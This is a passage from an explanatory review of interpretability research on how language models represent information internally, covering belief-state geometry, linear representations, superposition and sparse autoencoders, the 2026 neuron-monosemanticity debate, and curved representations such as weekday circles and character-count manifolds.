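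In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so the network might represent only those probabilities. In a second process, different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. This process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. For an observer who knows the position in the cycle, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer needs the first bit to predict the third. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The full geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers.

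### How attention computes the update

Bayesian updating is sequential because each belief depends on the one before, whereas attention processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single-layer transformer handles this mismatch on Mess3. Attention starts with the belief before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each token. Corrections for older tokens are smaller because the hidden state may have changed since.

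The two-state machine shows why this is only approximately right. A single 1 raises the belief in A from 0.5 by 0.227. The correction from an earlier 1 is multiplied by 0.8 for each step back, where 0.8 is the probability of staying minus the probability of switching. After two 1s the sum is 0.5 + 0.227 + 0.182 = 0.909, while the exact belief is 0.851. After three it is 1.055, which is too high to be a probability. The sums are too high because each correction is calculated as if the other 1s had not already made A likely. In the trained transformers, the activations after attention matched the geometry of such sums, and the feedforward layer then transformed them to match the geometry of the correct beliefs.

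This account makes testable predictions. In Mess3 the factor is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With x at 0.15, each step back should multiply the attention by 0.55, and the trained network's attention closely followed that curve. If x is above one third, the factor is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign. Attention shares cannot be negative, so one head should be unable to produce these corrections, but two heads with opposite outputs should be able to. Networks with one head did perform worse, and adding a second head fixed the problem. The theory is less complete for the feedforward step. Piotrowski and colleagues describe its bending but do not derive a formula for it.

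In this one-layer network, attention reads the vectors as they were before the layer changed them, so the belief computed at one position is not available to the next. The network rebuilds the belief from the tokens at each position. Recurrent networks carry a vector forward instead, but Shai and colleagues report that they show the same belief geometry on the same processes. Another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit process perfectly without a linear representation of beliefs. A belief state therefore specifies what a good predictor has to retain about the past, but not how it retains it.

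### Tracking several things at once

A belief state with a separate probability for every possible combination of author, topic, grammar and plot would need far more numbers than a residual stream has. A model could instead keep a separate belief about each. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers use joint or separate beliefs. They ran five processes side by side, each with three internal dimensions, and merged the five outputs into a single token so that the data did not show how many processes there were. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. Five separate beliefs need two numbers each, or 10 in total, and lose no information if the processes remain independent once the tokens are known.

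After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The theory predicted 10 if the network tracked the beliefs separately and 135 if it tracked them jointly. Results were similar in a network with 480 dimensions, more than enough for a joint belief. The team then replaced some tokens with random ones, which ties the beliefs together and makes separate tracking less accurate. The networks still started with about 10 dimensions and added more only later in training, when the noise was heavy enough. The theory specified these numbers in advance rather than being fitted to the results.

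Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the result to two processes that respond to each other's outputs. A linear map from the network's activations recovered the belief about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. They also replaced the belief about one process with a belief taken from a different sequence. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, which is evidence that the network uses these beliefs. The edit did not work for every process they tried. They also proved that any pair of interleaved sequences can be described as two interacting agents, so the existence of such a description is not evidence about a network, and the evidence has to come from the separate beliefs in its activations.

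### Larger models and ordinary text

All of these transformers were small and learned from artificial data. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", from one of 40 hidden processes, without changing its weights. The model had to infer both the process and its current state from the prompt. Linear maps recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

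Activations from sequences with only short-range patterns, which serve as a baseline for those figures, also gave surprisingly high values for most of the processes, so part of the fit comes from recent letters alone. The full process did better in most settings, by a margin that tracked the theoretical prediction. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions in the final third of the layers, the models' predictions shifted to match the new beliefs. They couldn't establish whether the part of a belief that goes beyond the next token affects later predictions.

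When edits were made to earlier layers of the Qwen and Llama models, however, later layers often erased the new belief's effect and restored the original prediction. Recovery from a disturbance is one of the three tests for sustained organisation, but here it's weak evidence of self-sustaining activity, because the later layers may have recomputed the prediction from information the edit left intact.

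Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a known process in ordinary-looking English rather than in strings of letters. While one model wrote, a program pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A second model, with 110 million parameters, was trained only on the resulting text. An ideal observer with full access to the first model could identify the current direction 76% of the time, and a linear readout of the second model's activations identified it 58% of the time. For the full belief, a probability distribution over the eight directions, the R² was 0.49. A control model reached 0.41 on the same documents, although it was trained on text in which the direction jumped at random and so could not have learned the ring structure. Most of the fit therefore came from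 recognising the current direction, and only a little from predicting which one was likely to follow.

With natural text, researchers don't know what the hidden states are and have to search for them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searches Google's Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Levinson looked for groups of items whose combined activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, the shapes that beliefs about three or four possibilities would fill, and found thirteen. Several unrelated items can also fill a triangle if each covers a different part of it, so Levinson tested whether position in the triangle predicted the next token better than any single item. Five of the thirteen groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly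 assembled groups did.

One of the five groups, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, also changed the model's writing when Levinson pushed activations towards a corner of its triangle. The best random group scored 0.358 for producing the intended kind of text, and this group scored 0.419. But it failed the prediction test in the interior of the triangle, where the model would be unsure which possibility was right and a belief would be most useful. Levinson could not check any of these triangles against correct beliefs, because nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary prose.

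## Are concepts stored as directions, as overlapping features or in single neurons?

Linear maps like the one that recovered belief states can recover many other things from a network. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts such as "French" or "female" as directions in activation space, and the activations for a text are roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts it involves. Olah, who helped found research into the insides of neural networks, traces the intuition to a result about word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

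The hypothesis does not specify how many directions can share one space or whether they align with individual neurons. The question about neurons became a public dispute in October 2026, although most of the field had considered it settled.

### Reading, writing and adding

The linear representation hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that a fixed weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly a concept is present. The second, which steering relies on, is that adding a fixed vector to the activations changes that concept and leaves others alone. The third is that when several concepts are present, their vectors add up.

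A space with two dimensions shows how reading and writing can come apart. Suppose the vector for "French" is (1, 0) and the vector for "formal" is (0.6, 0.8). A text that is French at strength 2 and formal at strength 1 then has the activations

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

The first number alone is too high a measure of how French the text is, because the vector for "formal" points partly the same way. The weights (1, −0.75) give the correct value, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, and they work at any level of formality. But they make a poor steering vector, because adding (1, −0.75) to the activations raises "French" by 1.56 and lowers "formal" by 0.94. Adding (1, 0) instead raises "French" by 1 and leaves "formal" unchanged. The best direction for reading a concept is therefore generally the wrong one for steering, unless the concepts' vectors are perpendicular.

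Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the claims precise for the last step of a language model. There the score of each word is λ · γ(word), where λ is the final vector for the text and γ(word) is a fixed vector for that word. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or actor and actress. The concept has a linear representation if a single direction g fits every pair:

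γ(queen) − γ(king) = α × g, with α greater than zero

The size of α may vary from pair to pair. Reading then follows from softmax, because the log odds of one word against the other are a weighted sum of the numbers in λ:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = α × (λ · g)

For writing, they look for a vector that can be added to λ to raise the odds of female over male words without affecting any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is English or French. This vector generally differs from g, as in the example above.

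Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. The usual choice is the dot product, but the model's output gives no reason to prefer it. Skewing all the word vectors and applying the opposite skew to the text vectors would change the angles between concepts but leave every prediction the same. A similarity of 0.6 between "French" and "formal" might therefore reflect only the choice of coordinates.

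Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product that makes independent concepts perpendicular. Under it, the reading and writing directions coincide. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors, a table of how their numbers vary together:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

For 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, most of the pairs that should be independent were close to perpendicular. This evidence covers contrasts between single words at the model's output. Inside a feedforward layer, the coordinates can't be skewed without changing the computation, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. This is one reason to expect individual neurons to matter.

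A linear representation also doesn't have to confine each concept to a single direction. Olah separates two claims that an earlier definition had combined: that concepts add together and grow by scaling, and that each concept has only one dimension. A concept that occupies a plane can satisfy the first claim without the second.

### Five features in two dimensions

Under any inner product, a space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. LLaMA 7B's representation space has 4,096 dimensions, too few for every person, place and idiom that a language model can tell apart to have its own perpendicular direction. Superposition is the proposal that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap slightly.

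Elhage and colleagues built the standard toy model of superposition in 2022. Its input x lists the strengths of n features. A matrix W squeezes them into a smaller number of dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, has to recover them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the squared error for each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. Each feature is zero in most inputs, and sparsity is the proportion of inputs in which it is zero.

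Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and the entries of WᵀW are the dot products between those directions. Suppose five features have directions of length 1, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Neighbours are 72° apart, so their dot product is cos 72° = 0.309. For corners that are not neighbours it is cos 144° = −0.809. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then

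WᵀWx = (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

ReLU removes the two negative numbers, but both neighbours still appear to be active at 0.309. A bias of −0.309 on every output removes them too, so the network recovers (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the squared error falls from 0.191 to 0.095. But the bias also makes feature 1 too weak and removes any feature with a strength below 0.309. Longer vectors would correct the output for features at full strength, but those below 0.309 would still be lost.

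Errors can be worse when two features are active. If features 1 and 2 are both at strength 1, the network happens to recover both perfectly. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, each suppresses the other, and the output is (0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0). This output is missing both active features and includes feature 2, which was inactive.

Such collisions are less common when features are sparser. If each feature is active 10% of the time, about 20% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is active 1% of the time, 2% do.

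Differences in importance can favor storing fewer features. Instead of arranging all five features in a pentagon, the network could store two perfectly, on perpendicular axes, and drop the other three. When a single feature is active at strength 1 and all five matter equally, this two-feature layout has an average error of 0.6, compared with 0.095 for the pentagon. If the two stored features are 100 times as important as the rest, the pentagon's average weighted error rises to 3.9, while the two-feature layout's remains 0.6.

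The training results agreed with this reasoning. With five features of decreasing importance and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features their own axes. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without ReLU never used superposition.

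Real networks have many more dimensions than the toy model, so their features can interfere less. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, or 0.016, although the combined interference from a hundred active features would be around 0.16. The toy model shows that superposition is possible and that gradient descent can find it. But it starts from a given list of sparse features, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

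### Undoing the overlap

If features overlap in a trained network, looking at neurons one at a time won't reveal them. Sparse autoencoders try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. For an activation vector a, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Ea + c)
â = Df + d

where D holds the directions in the dictionary, each of length 1, and f gives the strength of each. There are usually many more directions than numbers in a. Training minimises

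|a − â|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second, with strength set by λ, penalises using too many directions at once.

Anthropic researchers applied the method in 2023 to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, while the dictionary had separate items for inputs such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. In 2024 they built dictionaries of up to 34 million items for Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. One item responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they held this item's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the direction affected the model's behaviour as well as tracking the topic.

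Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how, on closer inspection, a dictionary feature that researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. When dictionaries were applied to practical tasks, such as lie detection, they generally did no better than simpler methods.

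### Why there is no single dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. They paired up features from different runs and counted a pair as shared if its directions were similar enough. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Some autoencoder designs produced more overlap than others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations, but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

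Sparse autoencoders can learn the wrong features partly because of their training objective. Suppose a network represents red and blue squares and circles by adding a colour vector and a perpendicular shape vector, each of length 1. A dictionary with the items "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" describes a red square with two items at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2. A dictionary with the items "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle" needs only one item at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries have four items and reproduce the activations perfectly, so the lower penalty will favour the combined items even if the network computes colour and shape separately.

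The features that a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first. The second autoencoder split a direction for "Einstein" into directions including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Even untrained transformers with random weights can yield dictionaries that do well on the usual summary scores, possibly because random layers preserve structure already in the text. Some dictionary entries from trained networks do reflect what those networks learned, but the scores alone aren't enough to identify them.

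The disagreement between runs undermines the practice of treating whatever features an autoencoder finds as the ones the network itself uses. None of this refutes superposition, since a poor method could miss the true features even in the toy model, where they exist by construction.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Researchers had turned to dictionaries because single neurons looked hopeless to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a Google image recogniser from 2014, and described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one possible cause of it. For instance, if two neurons stored two concepts along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1),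 each concept would involve both neurons, even though the space has a full dimension for each concept.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the activations of only a few neurons, sometimes just one, to see how widely language models spread each concept. Early layers used overlapping combinations of neurons for many features. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as whether the text was in French.

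On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, one of the discoverers of the cat-and-car neuron, announced that they had misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that networks mostly group related things together and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous examples. On the new reading, the neuron detects V shapes, which also fits its responses to other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

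*Zoom In* had also shown a circuit in which a car detector fed into neurons that mainly detected dogs, as if the car feature were stored across those neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published example.

The retrained versions of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence because the two explanations make different predictions about them. If a network uses superposition when it runs out of space, smaller networks should mix more unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories instead. One neuron might detect cars in general, while a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Improving the architecture without changing the size or training data also raised the share of last-layer neurons that were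 easy to interpret from almost none in the original network to 99–100%.

Cammarata proposes a process of "recursive generalization" to explain the neurons that still seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. As training proceeds, a neuron comes to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron could easily take "iy" and "do it yourself" for unrelated concepts.

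### Counting clean neurons

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used one language model to explain the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL. The project found about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using newer AI tools on a random sample of 500, now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. Changes in the tools and the standard of judgement can account for the difference, which is too large to be due to chance because a sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

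The audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave higher figures. They counted each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, because neurons in recent language models can activate strongly with either sign and the two signs can have different meanings. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay describes these audits as preliminary and says the figures depend on where the auditor sets the threshold for weak activations. One neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to his associates and MAGA hats. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but objects to presenting 1.7% and 90% as a rise on a single scale.

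Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Nanda thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The objection is reasonable, because a sufficiently abstract label can cover almost any collection of inputs. Nanda also noted that even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a list of those meanings couldn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with another harmless-looking neuron.

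### Testing neurons by what they do

On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion that Cammarata had promised. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which each token passes through only a few of many "expert" feedforward blocks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero in every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Someone interpreting the model can therefore ignore most weak activations, which are also the hardest to describe.

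They then traced which earlier components made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output, and grouped these pathways into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. To test written descriptions of the neurons, they had another language model use each description to judge which passages made the neuron fire and which were random text. It was 95% accurate, but this is an easy test, since a vague description would often be enough to rule out random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activations token by token. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that it could in principle have repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

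Their sparsity figure came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, an explanation of a single prediction may get longer as models grow. These measurements don't show whether individual neurons have one meaning.

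Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two things with almost nothing in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them stood for concepts related to the fact.

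Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several standards in current use, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description, playing a single causal role and being hard to divide into smaller parts. The "John" neuron meets the causal standard but not the one about coherent inputs. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies a finer standard by breaking the descriptions of what activates a neuron into small conditions and clustering them. One version found about five clusters per neuron in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because several clusters may belong to one main function.

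In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained vectors for steering the model. Neurons are thus a usable set of directions already present in the model. A learned dictionary requires training a second network, and its directions change with that network's random seed. Superposition may still occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

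### Does every computation consist of features?

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questioned whether any list of neurons or dictionary features could completely describe a network. The weak feature hypothesis is that networks represent many of the concepts they use as directions, and steering and probing support it well. The strong version is that a network's activity consists entirely of such features, so finding all of them and the connections between them would explain the network.

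Smith's main argument uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A programmer says that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is true and helps an opponent predict the program's moves, but neither the program's code nor its memory contains such a rule. The tendency arises from the way many other rules interact. A language model's caution or flattery could likewise be a disposition built into its weights, with no direction that becomes active whenever the model behaves that way.

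The argument shows that a behaviour could lack a corresponding feature, but it doesn't identify such a behaviour in a real language model. Steering with a vector may make a model more cautious even if the model never normally uses that vector, so successful steering is weaker evidence for the strong hypothesis than it may seem.

Some smaller networks are a direct counterexample to the idea that all concepts are stored as directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat a series of tokens. Some of the networks stored the token at each position by size instead of direction, much as the single number 7.35 can store the digits 7, 3 and 5. No fixed weighted sum can extract the 3. To recover it, one has to identify the 7, subtract it and then look at what remains,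 so Csordás and colleagues compare the representation to the layers of an onion.

No one has shown that language models store text this way, but some of their features are poorly described by a list of separate directions. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which places Sunday next to Monday. Seven unrelated directions would not capture that order.

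## When do representations form curves and other shapes?

A network that stored the day of the week along one direction would have to give each day a number, such as 0 for Monday and 6 for Sunday. That puts Sunday as far as possible from Monday, although the two are neighbours. No renumbering makes all the distances match those in the week, because the days form a cycle. The network also couldn't use a linear rule to move on by one day. Such a rule would have the form x → ax + b, and seven repetitions would have to return each day to its starting number. The only rule that does this leaves every number unchanged.

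A circle solves both problems. It puts day k at the point

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

With Monday as day 0, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so Monday is equally close to both. Adding n days rotates a point by the angle θ = 2πn/7:

(x, y) → (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

Saturday is at (−0.22, −0.97). Rotating it by three sevenths of a turn gives (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday, so the same rule works past the end of the week without a special case. The circle is a simple example of a manifold, which here means a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape within activation space.

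### Circles in language models

Any flat pattern of points has two coordinates, so a circle might just be two ordinary features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test to tell the difference. A pattern is reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate constrains the other, whatever the rotation.

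They grouped the items of sparse autoencoder dictionaries by the similarity of their directions and scored each group on this test. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the groups for days of the week (ranked 9th out of 1,000), years of the twentieth century (15th) and months (28th) formed circles. Few of the other high-ranking groups had an obvious meaning, so it is unclear how common such features are.

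GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly. Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, got 31 and 29 right, and did much better on months. In these models, Engels and colleagues replaced the circular part of the activations at the day's name with the point for another day, and set the rest to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. They also tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, points that real text would not produce, and found that the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

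These interventions show that the model uses the circle to represent the day in its calculation, but they don't show that it adds days by rotating the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses another method. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and converts 14 into February. When the team copied the relevant activations from this question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. When they copied activations from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, it still gave the correct sum for the month question 63% of the time.

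The model adds using circles whose periods suit decimal numbers: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4 and 14 share a point, while on the circle with period 20 they are on opposite sides. In one layer, 28 neurons perform most of this computation, and switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The model does not rotate the circle of months, although that circle alone would suggest it does. Feucht and colleagues studied a single model, so others may work differently.

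### A curve that counts characters

Emails and source code often break lines at a fixed width, so a language model trained on them has to predict where the breaks come. This is hard because tokens aren't labelled with their length in characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. In one of the paper's examples, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. That leaves room for a space and "tin" but not for a space and "aluminum", so the model should break the line before "aluminum".

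The model first estimates the length of the line so far. Attention heads in the first two layers attend to the previous line break and to recent tokens. They get a rough character count by assuming about four characters for each token since the break, then correct it for unusually long or short tokens. Each head in the first layer contributes an almost straight piece of the representation, and the pieces add up to a curve. The model thus largely recomputes the count at every position from the text of the line instead of keeping a running total.

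The vectors for the counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions of the residual stream. Nearby counts have similar vectors. As counts get further apart, the similarity turns negative and then positive again. Such ripples arise when a long curve must fit into a few dimensions while its neighbouring points stay distinguishable.

A weighted sum of the activations predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so it might seem that one direction would have been enough. It would fail at the next step, when the model compares the count i with the line width k. If i and k were single numbers, the attention score would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak where the line is nearly full. Suppose instead that both lie on a circle and that each character advances the angle by φ, with the longest line taking up less than one turn. By rotating the count forward by ε characters,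 a head can produce the score

cos(φ × (k − i − ε))

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain. Claude's curve has more dimensions than a circle, but its heads use the same trick. Before the rotation, the vectors for a count and for an equal line width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After it, the vector for a count lines up almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly greater width.

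One such head is not enough, because it gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. The model uses several, usually about three per layer, with different values of ε, and their sum separates cases that a single head can't. The model then represents the remaining space and the next word's length in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary can separate the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. On its own, this boundary scored 0.91 at predicting real line breaks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

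Several interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count seriously harmed the model's predictions only where a line break came next, and replacing the activations with the average for a different count changed the model's decision to break the line. Gurnee and colleagues also created something like a visual illusion by inserting "@@", a marker used in programmers' lists of code changes, into ordinary prose. This disrupted the prediction of the line break because heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@". Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only moderate effects. They did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one limit.

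Ten dictionary features describe the same curve in pieces, with each feature responding to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Together they represent the count nearly as well as the curve does. But they explain less well how the model compares two lengths, because they replace a single rotation with a long list of interactions between features.

### Where the shapes come from

Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, argues in *The World Inside Neural Networks* that these shapes reflect the structure of the world, which leaves traces in the training data. Parts of this broad claim have a precise mathematical form.

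Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of a year arranged in a loop. They assume that two values a small distance d apart have activations whose cosine similarity is about 1 − cd², for some constant c. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, which is about √(2c) × d here. Every small step is therefore scaled by the same factor, and so is any path made of small steps. This makes distances along the curve proportional to distances between the values, however much the curve bends.

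GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years are spaced farther apart than earlier ones. Modell and colleagues got a very good fit, with a correlation of 0.99, when they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1990 to 1991 is about four times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They adopted the logarithm only after calendar years had failed to fit, so this is weaker evidence for their theory than a successful prediction would be. The theory also assumes that similar values have similar activations, and does not explain why.

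Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes from how often words appear near each other. In ordinary text, the count for a pair of months depends mostly on how many months separate them. This is a symmetry because shifting both months by the same amount barely changes the count.

Four seasons are enough to show how a symmetry of this kind produces a circle. Suppose a table records how strongly each pair of seasons is associated in text: 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. Simple word-embedding programs, which give each word a vector based on such tables, keep the table's strongest eigenvectors, the patterns that multiplication by the table only rescales. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the two strongest are

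(1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1)

and the table multiplies each by 1.6. With these two patterns as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons go round a circle in the right order. A weaker pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), which the table multiplies by only 0.4, adds a ripple.

For the months, the patterns are sine and cosine waves. If association falls off exponentially with the time between two months, the size of the nth wave is proportional to

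1/√(1 + (πnσ)²)

where σ sets how far the association reaches. The slowest wave is the largest and produces the circle, and the faster ones produce ripples. Historical years don't wrap round, so the same theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. These predictions closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations inside language models.

Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so they link the months indirectly. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but number words, which have no season, could not restore it. The shape therefore comes from the vocabulary as a whole, which helps explain why it is so robust.

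This theory predicts and explains the geometry of word embeddings. The proofs don't extend to language models, whose activations for a word depend on its context. For example, the circle of months became rounder from layer to layer when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, and the theory doesn't cover that change.

### Steering along a curve

Adding a steering vector moves activations in a straight line, which takes them off a curved manifold. On the circle of weekdays, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where there is no day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight paths with curved ones in Llama 3.1 8B. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight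 line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words.

They also tested whether distance along the curve or straight-line distance between activations better matched the differences between the model's output distributions. For questions about people's ages, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with those differences, and straight-line distance only 0.36. For weekdays, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.89. The activations came from layer 28 of 32, close enough to the output that we should expect some match. At layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found the addition, the answer was not yet on the circle of weekdays, so the right curve for steering depends on the layer.

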